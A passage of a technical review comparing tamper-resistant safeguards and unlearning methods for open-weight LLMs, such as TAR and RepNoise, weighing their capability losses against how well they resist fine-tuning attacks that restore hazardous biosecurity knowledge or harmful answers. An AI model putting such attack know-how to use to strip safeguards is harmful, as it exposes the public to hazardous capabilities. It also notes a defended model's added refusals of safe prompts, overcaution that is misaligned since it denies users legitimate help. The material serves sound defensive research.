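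The training code may show whether TAR uses the damaged model as its reference. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) published the code, including the script for the biosecurity model, in *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"*. If the script uses the damaged model, changing the reference would be a simple way to try to reduce TAR's capability loss.

### What the economics experiment can show

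If training on retain text can repair some of the loss, ordinary users might be able to do the same by fine-tuning the released model. The economics experiment is the closest test of this. In the final version, two passes over harmless economics texts raised accuracy on high-school economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% in the biosecurity model and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the chemical security model. Forget accuracy rose by 2.0 points in the biosecurity model and fell by 0.9 points in the chemical security model.

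The biosecurity model gained 7.5 points in the earlier version of the paper and 5.0 in the final one. The gain shrank almost entirely because the starting score was higher, as the final score barely changed (64.2% in the earlier version and 64.7% in the final one). Fine-tuning may have restored the model to about its original level in economics, or these texts may bring any similar model to about 64%. Without an undefended model for comparison, both explanations remain possible.

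A more informative experiment would fine-tune the TAR model on economics and then test it on law or history. Economics texts contain little about either, so if those scores also rose by several points, the knowledge must have survived TAR in a suppressed form. If only the economics score rose, the model more likely learned the material anew. Tamirisa and colleagues report only the economics and forget scores.

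The paper warns that users who try to repair the model by fine-tuning may leave it performing badly in general if their harmless training data happens to contain material from the forget set. A hospital, for example, would find it hard to rule this out because the forget set contains so much ordinary cell biology.

### Other ways to make TAR stronger, and later tests

A developer can strengthen TAR without changing λ_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64, a real attacker's loss stayed high for longer each time. They conclude that a developer can use more computing power to increase robustness. Adding the extra kind of simulated attacker gained 9.7 points of protection, twice as much as quadrupling λ_TR. These changes might be better than raising λ_TR, but the paper gives no retain accuracy for the shorter attacks or the smaller set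 of attackers, so how the changes affect general capability is unknown.

An independent replication found a similar loss on MMLU. For *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues applied TAR to the same Llama model with much less data (1,600 passages of hazardous biology and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia). MMLU accuracy fell from 64% to 54%, a loss of 26% of the margin above chance, compared with 30% in the original. The model's conversation scores fell much further. They saved eight versions at even intervals during training, which gives another way to vary the strength of the defense. The 54% is from the version with the best balance between forgetting and general ability.

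In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used these saved models to test how far the damage spreads. They started from 584 topics in the WMDP biosecurity questions, found related Wikipedia articles at increasing distances in meaning, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from them. With most unlearning methods, accuracy was lowest near the hazardous topics and recovered further away. With TAR, it dropped steeply and stayed low at every distance. Spillover from biology doesn't easily explain this pattern, which fits the suspicion that the resistance gradient damages the model broadly. The result doesn't prove this for the original TAR models, because the replication used different data and produced a much less fluent model.

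Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily during RMU training. With ELM, another unlearning method, accuracy fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, so longer training does not always increase capability loss. TAR's capability loss could also rise and fall during its 750 updates, in which case the best point to stop might be before the end.

Another approach is to limit the capability loss in advance and see how much resistance is possible within that limit. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) does this for a method that, like TAR, trains against a simulated attacker. It allows MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one point during unlearning, and reports better resistance than TAR. The paper also suggests that simulated attacks help because ordinary unlearning may only make the harmful parts of a network dormant, which leaves training unable to find and remove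 them. A simulated attack would reactivate those parts so that training could act on them. If that hypothesis is right, training against simulated attacks need not cause a large loss of general capability, and much of TAR's loss would come from how it implements such training.

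## Representation noising: a defense reported to cost about one point

Representation noising (RepNoise) aims for tamper resistance without simulating attacks. It pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, so that the model retains less information an attacker could use when fine-tuning it. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, and concluded that it "does not degrade the general capability of LLMs". The model lost about one point on standard multiple-choice tests, compared with 7.5 to 12.6 points for TAR. Training took less than two hours on four GPUs.

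Representation noising was meant to protect refusals, not to remove a field of knowledge such as virology. Rosati and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public collection covering 14 kinds of harm, including animal abuse and violent crime. They had the original Llama-2 model write a refusal or another safe answer to each question. The main version of the defense makes one pass over 10,000 of these pairs.

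### The three terms of the loss

Training minimizes

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

- ℓ_stability is the ordinary next-token loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's normal behavior.
- ℓ_noise is the distance between the model's activations on harmful answers and Gaussian noise. Lowering it scrambles those activations.
- ℓ_ascent is the next-token loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss (hence "gradient ascent"), which makes the harmful answers less likely.

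Gradient ascent can make harmful answers unlikely by changing mostly the last few layers. The earlier activations stay intact, so an attacker has little to repair. The noise term is meant to prevent this by acting on every layer. Depth seems to matter, because the defense gave no protection when Rosati and colleagues froze the earliest third of the layers during training.

In theory, ℓ_noise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Calculating it would require knowing the full distribution of activations on harmful text, and the developer has only samples. RepNoise therefore estimates a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as follows:

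1. Run the model on a batch of harmful answers and record the activations a at one layer. RepNoise uses the layer's own output, before the model adds it to the running total from earlier layers, because after that addition neighboring layers look much alike.
2. Draw a set of random vectors z from a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Compare pairs of vectors with a kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones.
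4. Combine the average similarities: MMD² = avg k(a, a′) + avg k(z, z′) − 2 · avg k(a, z).
5. Repeat for every layer and average the results.

If the activations and the noise follow the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. If the activations cluster somewhere else, they resemble each other more than they resemble the noise, and the distance is positive. RepNoise uses kernels of several widths σ to detect both small and large differences.

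RepNoise also applies gradient ascent layer by layer. A language model's final step converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. RepNoise runs that step on each earlier layer's activations too and raises the resulting loss.

### Keeping gradient ascent from damaging the model

Harmful answers consist mostly of ordinary words. If training makes "Here are some tips on how to" less likely in an answer about pickpocketing, it changes weights that the model also uses for answers about gardening. The loss also has no upper limit, which is one reason TAR's developers maximized entropy instead.

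*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tests an unlearning method called gradient difference, which raises the loss on forget text and lowers it on retain text, much like RepNoise without the noise term. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 64% to 52% on MMLU and from 7.8 to 1.3 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible grade is 1. So a retain term alone doesn't guarantee a usable model if the gradient ascent on the forget text is too strong.

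RepNoise limits the ascent in three further ways. The first is a small weight: the main settings are α = 1 and β = 0.001. (The equation attaches β to the ascent term, while the pseudocode attaches it to the noise term. The equation is probably right, since an appendix describes a low β as putting less importance on raising the harmful loss.)

RepNoise also uses the logarithm of ℓ_ascent in practice, because the raw loss can grow large enough to dominate the other terms. The gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, so the same gradient of ℓ has less effect as the loss grows. Its effect at a loss of 10 is a fifth of its effect at a loss of 2.

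RepNoise's last safeguard is a mask that leaves the tokens shared by both texts in a pair out of the noise and ascent terms. Both texts start with the same question, so without the mask the stability term would train the model to predict the question while the ascent term trained it not to. The noise term would also scramble the model's activations on the question, leaving it unable to process the request well enough to refuse it sensibly.

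One weakness of the stability term is that its data consist of safe answers to harmful questions. Unlike TAR's retain data, which include biology passages and general instructions, RepNoise's main training set contains nothing that directly protects arithmetic, law or everyday conversation. Those abilities survive only if the other two terms hardly disturb them.

### The reported losses

Rosati and colleagues tested the defended model on five common capability benchmarks, three of which are new to this report. ARC-easy has grade-school science questions, Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which of two nouns a sentence refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

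| Test | Random guessing | Llama-2-7B-chat | With RepNoise | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 46% | 45% | 1 | 5% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 58% | 57% | 1 | 3% |
| ARC-easy | 25% | 74% | 72% | 2 | 4% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 66% | 66% | 0 | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | Varies by question | 38% | 37% | 1 | – |

The average loss is 1.0 points, with or without TruthfulQA. On the four tests with a fixed chance level, the model lost an average of 3% of its above-chance accuracy. These figures are rough because the published scores are whole percentages, so a reported one-point drop could be from almost zero to almost two points.

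Llama-2 started 21 points above chance on MMLU, about half the margin of the Llama-3 model used for TAR, so a one-point fall is proportionally as large as a two-point fall in Llama-3. The loss is still small, and similar to the average loss of 1.5 points for the ordinary unlearning methods in the TAR comparison.

None of these tests requires the model to write anything, and Rosati and colleagues did not test conversation, mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning. Their closest test to writing was fine-tuning both models on five tasks that turn text into structured records, such as turning a video game description into a list of the game's features. Before fine-tuning, the defended model scored the same as the original or slightly higher, and it learned the tasks as well as the original did. This is decent evidence that harmless fine-tuning still works, but filling in records takes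 much less fluency than writing an essay.

The clearest loss, reported in an appendix, is on XSTest, a set of prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a request to define a bomb. The original model fully answered 88% of the safe prompts, and the defended model only 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model answers but also objects. The size of the gap is approximate, because the percentages fit 151 scored answers for the original model and 133 for the defended one, although the test has 250 safe prompts. Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small but significant. It could easily matter more to users than one point on MMLU, and one might expect it from a stability term that trains mainly on refusals.

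### How the settings affect resistance

Rosati and colleagues measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on harmful answers and then having a classifier rate its answers to new harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table shows how changes to the defense affect the result of the strongest attack in their main experiments.

| Version of the defense | Harmfulness after the attack |
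|---|---|
| No defense | 0.73 |
| RepNoise, main settings | 0.12 |
| No noise term | 0.71 |
| No ascent term | 0.74 |
| No mask | 0.74 |
| No layer-by-layer ascent | 0.65 |
| β ten times smaller | 0.75 |
| β ten times larger | 0.38 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes over the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| 1,000 training pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 training pairs | 0.68 |
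| 5,000 training pairs | 0.00 |
| Two other random seeds | 0.75 and 0.77 |

Almost every change removes most of the protection. Even the random seed, which should not matter, affects whether the defense works, and it held for only one seed out of three. The main settings were chosen by searching a grid of 630 combinations, so their success seems lucky rather than typical.

Rosati and colleagues report no capability scores for any of these variants, so we can't tell how RepNoise's capability loss grows with its strength. Its strength is also hard to adjust. A developer using TAR can raise λ_TR to get more resistance, with some loss of general knowledge, but training with RepNoise for twice as long made the model *easier* to attack. More data helped, and Rosati and colleagues suggest collecting still more, but the effect on general capability is unknown.

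They also applied RepNoise to Llama-2-13B-chat and four small Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After attack, the harmfulness scores were all 0.12 or lower, and many were exactly 0.00. Some of these successes are doubtful as evidence of precise protection. Rosati and colleagues note that the very low scores often come from models whose writing falls apart during the attack, and they give an example in which a Qwen model produces garbled sentences about corn. (The 0.00 for 5,000 training pairs could have the same cause.)

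The larger Llama and the Qwen models needed a learning rate 50 times higher than the one used for the model in the capability table. Training at that rate might damage capabilities much more, even before any attack, but the paper includes no capability tests for these models. The one-point figure therefore comes from a single training run of one model.

### The MT-Bench comparison

In the TAR paper's comparison, RepNoise scores 6.2 on MT-Bench, 1.9 points below the undefended model's 8.1. The undefended model is Llama-3 and RepNoise was built on Llama-2, so this gap doesn't measure how much RepNoise lowered the score.

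The undefended Llama-2-7B-chat scored about 6.3 on the public leaderboard of LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench. The loss is therefore around 0.1 points, which is too small to mean much because the same model's score can differ by that much between evaluations. For example, the undefended Llama-3 model scored 8.1 in the TAR paper but 8.00 in *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), a paper about converting language models to a faster design.

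The same correction applies to R2D2's score of 6.0. *The Mamba in the Llama* lists R2D2's base model, Zephyr-7B, at 7.34, so R2D2 seems to have lost about 1.3 points rather than 2.1.

### A rerun on Llama-3

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* provides a proper before-and-after comparison. Rosati is one of its authors, so the rerun involved someone who knew the method. The study used RepNoise to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with other methods, including circuit breaking. AGIEval, in the table below, contains questions from exams written for people, such as college entrance tests.

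| | No defense | RepNoise | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64% | 59% | 61% |
| AGIEval | 41% | 37% | 44% |
| MT-Bench | 7.8 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Biosecurity questions (WMDP), before attack | 70% | 29% | 26% |
| Biosecurity questions, after the most effective tampering attack | 71% | 65% | 66% |

RepNoise lowered the model's MMLU score by five points, or 13% of its above-chance accuracy, and its MT-Bench score by 0.7 points, a much larger loss than on Llama-2. It also gave almost no protection, because an attacker could bring the biosecurity score back to 65%. Circuit breaking wasn't designed to resist fine-tuning, but it resisted it about as well and reduced general capability less.

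The cause of the larger loss is unclear because the two RepNoise experiments used different base models, data, settings and tasks. The task probably matters a lot, since MMLU tests biology and medicine but has no requests for help with crimes such as theft. Removing biology knowledge should therefore lower an MMLU score more than protecting refusals does. In the biology experiment, the researchers also tuned RepNoise to suppress biology knowledge while preserving general ability, not to resist attacks, so a more resistant version might have lost more or less general ability.

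Hossain and colleagues don't fill this gap, because none of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they tested used RepNoise.

### Is the defense cheap because it is weak?

In the main experiments, RepNoise trained on the same examples that the attacker later used. It did about as well when the attacker used other BeaverTails questions, including kinds of harm left out of the defense training. But when Rosati and colleagues attacked with 100 examples from a different collection of harmful questions, the harmfulness score rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 when the same attack used 100 BeaverTails examples.

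The defense can even backfire. After the mildest attack with toxic text, the model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.63 for toxicity, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. Attacks that used BeaverTails data could also succeed if the attackers trained more aggressively or for longer. TAR's developers ran five attacks with another dataset, which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18.8% to an average of 74.5%. They didn't run these attacks on an undefended Llama-2, so the result doesn't show whether RepNoise helped a little or not at all. Qi and colleagues, who also retested the method, caution against relying too heavily on defenses of this kind.

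Training the defense on another kind of data can protect against attacks that use it. When Rosati and colleagues extended the defense with 230 questions from the new collection, an attack with the remaining 100 reached only 0.01. But a developer would have to anticipate every kind of data an attacker might use, and the paper doesn't report how this extra training affected general capability.

There is also little sign that the version in the capability table, with β = 0.001, removed much information. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text using only the model's activations. If RepNoise had turned the harmful activations into noise with no trace of the original text, the classifier should have lost much of the information it relies on. Its accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower for this version than for the original model, a difference that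 could easily be chance. The paper's main text reports a clearer drop, but for an earlier version with β = 4, which resisted the strongest attack poorly and has no published capability scores.

The MMD estimate may partly explain this. It compares the activations as a group with noise, and the group can look random even though each activation still identifies the text it came from. The model can therefore have a low noise loss while keeping most of its information about harmful text.

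It is therefore plausible that Llama-2 lost little general capability under RepNoise because the method changed little beyond the model's response to one dataset. The rerun on Llama-3 complicates that explanation, because RepNoise gave weak protection there and still lost five points on MMLU. In the same study, TAR lost ten points but held the biosecurity score to 36% after the most effective tampering attack, compared with 65% for RepNoise. No published test has found a version of RepNoise that resists unfamiliar attack data and loses only one point.

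## Fluency and reasoning in independent tests of defended models

The experiment in which RepNoise lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by five points was part of a larger comparison. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every method used the same small training sets that TAR used in that experiment, and the researchers saved eight versions of the model for each method. They also tested the corrected biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, for a total of 65 models.

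Three of the eight methods are RMU, RepNoise and TAR. RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training to RMU, which disturbs the model's activations during training so that the unlearning has to work even when they are disturbed. ELM trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. PB&J finds changes to the activations that do the most harm on the text to be forgotten and the least on everything else. The other two methods, circuit breaking and gradient difference, were at opposite ends of the ranking.

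### How circuit breaking and gradient difference work

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains a model until its activations on forget text are at right angles to the original model's activations on the same text. A second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to where they were. A model trained this way to resist harmful requests responds to them, by design, with random-looking text instead of a polite refusal, and should write normally the rest of the time.

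Circuit breaking may disturb the model so little partly because its requirement is fairly loose, although the comparison doesn't test this. RMU pushes activations toward one particular random vector, while circuit breaking allows any direction perpendicular to the original activation, and a space with thousands of dimensions has a great many of those.

Gradient difference works on the model's predictions instead of its activations:

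loss = L_retain − β · L_forget

L_retain and L_forget are the next-token losses on the two kinds of text. In this study β was 14, so the training put far more weight on raising the forget loss than on lowering the retain loss. (The comparable weight in the study's version of RepNoise was 0.01, though RepNoise also dampens the term in other ways.)

### The utility score

The researchers combined three tests into one measure of general ability, which they call utility:

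utility = ¼ · MMLU + ¼ · AGIEval + ½ · (MT-Bench / 10)

MT-Bench gets the most weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency as well as knowledge.

The unlearning score then sets the loss of hazardous knowledge against the loss of utility:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP biosecurity accuracy − fall in utility) / (original WMDP biosecurity accuracy − 25%)

The undefended model scores 0 by definition. A model that falls to the guessing rate on hazardous biology and loses nothing else scores 1.

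In practice, MT-Bench accounts for more than half of the possible drop in utility. Llama-3 scores only 39 points above chance on MMLU, so falling to chance would lower utility by a quarter of that, or about 10 points. A drop on AGIEval could also lower utility by at most 10 points, while a drop on MT-Bench could lower it by 34, because the original model's grade of 7.8 could fall to the minimum of 1.

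### The scores by method

For each method, the researchers published results for the version with the highest unlearning score. The last column of the table shows that score recalculated without MT-Bench, with MMLU and AGIEval weighted equally.

| Method | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Unlearning score | Score without MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70% | 64% | 41% | 7.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
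| Circuit breaking | 26% | 61% | 44% | 7.6 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 37% | 7.6 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| PB&J | 31% | 63% | 40% | 7.8 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 42% | 6.8 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 59% | 37% | 7.1 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 60% | 39% | 7.1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 52% | 32% | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| TAR | 28% | 54% | 31% | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

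Circuit breaking came first, ahead of ELM, but only because it scored three points higher on AGIEval than the undefended model did. There is no obvious reason why unlearning biology would make a model better at college entrance questions, so the gain is probably noise and the lead over ELM means little.

The ranking also doesn't measure tamper resistance, because the researchers calculated these scores before attacking the models. After fine-tuning, circuit breaking lost most of its protection, while TAR kept most of its own. The researchers still call TAR's robustness unremarkable, given how little general ability the model had left.

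TAR and gradient difference score far below the rest, almost entirely because of MT-Bench. The researchers read some of the models' output and also concluded that the main problem was poor fluency.

### How a model can answer questions but not write

TAR's score works out as follows. The undefended model has a utility of 16 points from MMLU, 10.25 from AGIEval and 39 from MT-Bench, or 65.25 in total. The TAR model has 13.5, 7.75 and 6, or 27.25. It therefore lost 38 points of utility, and 33 of them came from MT-Bench. It also lost 42 points of hazardous biology, so its unlearning score is

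(42 − 38) / 45 = 0.09

The same model kept about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU but scored only 0.2 points above the lowest possible grade on MT-Bench. It can barely put together an answer, though someone who saw only the MMLU result would expect it to be noticeably weaker but still usable.

This is possible when a multiple-choice test compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose a damaged model puts 90% of its probability on nonsense, 4% on C and 2% on each of the other letters. The test counts C as the model's answer and gives full credit if C is correct. If the model had to write the answer itself, it would produce nonsense nine times out of ten.

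Much milder damage can also ruin long answers. If a model picks a nonsense token only 1% of the time, its chance of writing 200 tokens without one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Each mistake then becomes part of the text the model continues from, which makes further mistakes more likely.

Removing MT-Bench from the formula hardly changes the order. RMU moves from fourth to second, and TAR is still last. But TAR's score rises from 0.09 to 0.71, and gradient difference, at 0.77, is practically level with RMU+LAT. With equal weights for all three tests, TAR would score 0.30 and gradient difference 0.36. So the choice of weights doesn't decide which methods do worst, but it does decide whether they look like failures or merely like weaker options. (Different weights might also have led the researchers to publish different versions of the models.)

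Stopping TAR's training earlier wouldn't have helped much. The published version scored highest among the candidates, so in every other candidate the loss of hazardous knowledge exceeded the loss of utility by at most about 4 points. A version that still wrote as well as the original would have kept almost all of its hazardous knowledge.

### Which TAR model was it?

The results table doesn't show whether its TAR scores are for one of the eight versions trained for the study or for the model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. They are plausibly for the released model, since Qi and colleagues measured almost the same scores for it, 28.1% on the biosecurity questions and about 55% on MMLU. If so, the ten-point loss on MMLU is a second measurement of the same model rather than a replication of the method.

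If the scores describe a newly trained version, it had 200 updates instead of the original's 750 and simulated attacks of 16 steps instead of 64. Its retain set was Wikipedia text, without the instructions and answers that Tamirisa and colleagues had included. Training on that text might do little to protect conversational ability. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because six other methods used the same retain text and kept MT-Bench grades of 6.8 or higher.

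### Mathematics, reasoning and programming

In a study that first appeared in December 2024, Qi and colleagues tested the released TAR biosecurity models on a wider range of tasks than Tamirisa and colleagues had. They tested both the first release, whose retain data was contaminated, and the corrected one.

Most of these tests require the model to write out an answer. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and MATH has harder mathematics. BBH has 23 reasoning tasks that were difficult for language models of the time. In HumanEval, the model completes short programs, which the tester then runs. For TruthfulQA, Qi and colleagues graded written answers on whether they were both true and informative.

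They also found that the corrected model was sensitive to whether the prompt includes a special token marking the start of a text, which users rarely see. The table's scores for the undefended model and the first release are from whichever format gave the better result.

| Test | No defense | First TAR release | Corrected release, with start token | Corrected release, without start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
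| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| MATH | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| BBH | 56.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | 54.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2% | 27.6% | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| MT-Bench | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The corrected model lost 11 points on MMLU, close to the original measurement. But on GSM8K it lost 70 points even in its better format, falling from 75% of the word problems solved to 5%.

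Qi and colleagues attribute the low scores to nonsensical output. In one example, the model's answer to a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs begins with her name and the correct number of eggs, then turns into fragments of words, computer code and other languages. An answer to a BBH question starts with a relevant sentence, then breaks down in the same way. Qi and colleagues add that Huang and colleagues had also seen TAR models collapse like this.

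The GSM8K score therefore depends on both mathematical ability and the ability to write a readable solution. The tester looks for a number after a set marker at the end of the solution, so a model that can't write readably fails even if it could have done the arithmetic. The reason for the failure doesn't matter much to a user who wants the problem solved, but giving the model the same problems with four possible answers would help separate the two abilities. Qi and colleagues don't report such a test.

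MMLU scores also change little when scores on the other tests change a lot. Between the first release and the corrected one, the best BBH score rose by more than 21 points and the best HumanEval score by 17, while MMLU fell by less than one. Removing the start token raised the corrected model's HumanEval score from 0% to 21.1% and changed its MMLU score by 0.3 points. The undefended model's scores changed by no more than about 6 points on any test.

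Qi and colleagues' main comparison uses the better format for each test, which favors TAR. It pairs 5.3 on MT-Bench with 24.9% on BBH, but no single format gives both scores. With the start token, the model's conversation is mediocre and it can't complete any programs, while without the token it completes some programs but its conversation is very poor.

The choice of format may also explain part of the disagreement over TAR's MT-Bench grade, which is 5.3 or 2.3 here and 1.2 in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The two studies also graded differently, since the undefended model got 6.8 here and 7.8 there. TAR lowered the grade in every case, but by anywhere from 1.5 to 6.6 points depending on the study and the format, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

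### Harmless biology questions

To test open-ended answers on topics close to the forbidden subject, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?". They measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Unlike the usual perplexity test, this one scored text that the defended model wrote itself.

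In the prompt format where the corrected TAR model did best, the average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR release and 16.4 for the corrected one. In the three other formats, the corrected model's perplexity ranged from 45 to 92, while the undefended model's never went above 6. When asked to define enzymes, the corrected model produced fragments of text in several languages and then repeated the number 1.

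Cleaning the retain data removed biology that the model was supposed to forget. The model trained on the cleaned data wrote much worse about harmless biology, but its reasoning and programming partly recovered. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the two releases come from separate training runs.

Perplexity under GPT-2 is a crude measure of fluency, since repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores low. In one format, the first TAR release scored 2.4, better than the undefended model's 5.8, though the defense probably did not improve the model's writing. The measure is more convincing when perplexity is very high, as it is for the corrected model, where the examples also support it.

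### RepNoise and the other methods

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise only for its resistance to attacks and published no mathematics, reasoning or writing scores for it, so their findings about lost abilities apply to TAR alone. The best direct evidence on RepNoise's fluency is its 0.7-point loss on MT-Bench in the eight-method comparison, which is much smaller than TAR's.

The same comparison shows that unlearning doesn't have to damage fluency. PB&J's MT-Bench grade was the same as the original model's, and circuit breaking and ELM each lost only 0.2 points. Before any attack, all three suppressed most of the hazardous biology knowledge. But no method in the comparison both resisted fine-tuning and left the model fluent. TAR was the only one of the eight that resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks, and it had the lowest MT-Bench grade.

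### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues respond to Qi and colleagues in an appendix to the final version of their paper. They acknowledge the contaminated retain data and attribute some of the disagreement about attacks to a software bug that had limited the shuffling of the training data. They maintain that TAR's resistance is consistent against 500-step attacks.

The reply doesn't mention the scores for mathematics, reasoning and programming, or the garbled answers about biology. The paper's abstract still describes the method as "preserving benign capabilities". Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between capability and robustness, but they report an MT-Bench grade only for the refusal model. All their capability scores for the models that restrict knowledge come from multiple-choice questions.

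## TamperBench: format errors, lost knowledge and a plain fine-tuning control

A model can fail a written test because it doesn't know the answer or because it can't give the answer in the required form. Qi and colleagues' tests of TAR's biosecurity models couldn't distinguish these causes, because the garbled solutions didn't show whether the models could still do arithmetic. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues partly separated the two by regrading a TAR model's answers for content instead of format. They also rebuilt several other defenses. For one of these, they ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the defense, a kind of control missing from the TAR paper.

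### How TamperBench measures capability

TamperBench's main capability score is accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. The prompt includes a few solved examples, and the model must write an answer containing a letter, which a program then searches for. A model can lose a point because it lacks the knowledge, reasons badly, ignores the instruction to give a letter, or gets confused by the examples.

When tampering substantially lowered the MMLU-Pro score, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and code usually fell too. In an earlier version of the study, however, Hossain and colleagues found a weaker link with mathematics when they compared score changes across 16 attacked variants of two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each. Changes in MMLU-Pro correlated strongly with changes in IFEval (541 prompts with instructions that a program can check) and MBPP (974 short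 Python exercises), but only weakly with changes in MATH. They attribute the weak correlation to MATH's narrower subject and its marking, which accepts only exact matches.

Both checks covered damage from tampering, not from defenses. The tests might agree less well for a defended model, particularly on mathematics, where Qi and colleagues found some of TAR's largest losses.

### A drop from 45% to 18%

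Among the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in TamperBench, the TAR model stands out for scoring 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

| | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Score when a program looks for the letter | About 45% | 18% |
| Answers that contain no letter | 0% | 22% |
| Score when a language model grades the content | – | 24% |

In the answers without a letter, the model usually wrote out the text of one of the options. If the correct option were "C. Mitochondria", it might write only "Mitochondria", which the program would mark wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore gave the question, the options and the model's answer to another language model to judge whether the answer was right. The score rose to 24%.

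The undefended model scores about 35 points above chance. TAR removed 27 of those points (77%) by the program's count and 21 (60%) by the judge's. Both percentages are far larger than the 30% that Tamirisa and colleagues measured for their biosecurity model on MMLU.

Format errors can't explain most of the drop. Even if every answer without a letter had been correct, the model would have scored 18 + 22 = 40%, still below the undefended model's score. Answers with a letter made up 78% of the total, and if they account for the whole score of 18%, only 23% of them were right.

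Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop to format in their main text, but the scores in their appendix differ by only 6. The 8 is probably left over from an earlier version of the study, in which the TAR model scored 16% on a sample of 140 questions and the judge's score was already 24%. If they didn't repeat the judging on the larger sample, the 18% and 24% in the appendix come from different sets of questions, so 6 isn't exact either. With either figure, format accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop.

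The remaining 20 or so points are wrong answers, which don't necessarily reflect lost knowledge. MMLU-Pro questions often require several steps of reasoning, and a model that writes badly may make a mistake partway through and pick the wrong option even if it retains the relevant facts. The judge scores only the final answer. Comparing the probabilities the models assign to the ten answer letters on the same questions would help show how much knowledge remains.

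The other four defended models scored at least 40%. One of them, Triplet, was trained to have similar activations on different harmful prompts, so that it can't give detailed answers to any of them. It scored 44% in the earlier version of the study, the same as the undefended model. Another, ReFAT, scored 40%, but the standard error with 140 questions is about 4 points, so it may have lost nothing. TAR's drop is several times larger than any plausible sampling error.

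### Which TAR model did they test?

Hossain and colleagues call the model Llama-3-8B-TAR, a name that could refer to the refusal model, any of the three knowledge models, or the corrected biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues released later.

Most of the evidence suggests that the TAR model in TamperBench was the refusal model. TamperBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests, and Hossain and colleagues write that they study only defenses based on refusal, not defenses that remove knowledge. The model's failures were also closer to what one would expect from the refusal model, which could still hold a conversation. It gave a letter 78% of the time and often wrote out a proper option when it didn't, while the corrected biosecurity model wrote fragments of code and foreign words when Qi and colleagues tested it.

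Hossain and colleagues say that their result is consistent with the published fall in the biosecurity model's MMLU score, from 67.3% to 54.7%. If they tested the refusal model, they compared two different models as well as two different tests. Tamirisa and colleagues published no MMLU score for the refusal model to check the result against.

The 18% probably belongs to the refusal model. If so, a fairly short round of TAR training with a tamper-resistance weight of only 0.1 removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy on a hard reasoning test. That would suggest TAR for refusals reduces general capability considerably more than the original paper indicates. If the 18% belongs to a biosecurity model instead, it mostly confirms what Qi and colleagues had already found about TAR's written answers.

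### Rebuilt defenses, and a control

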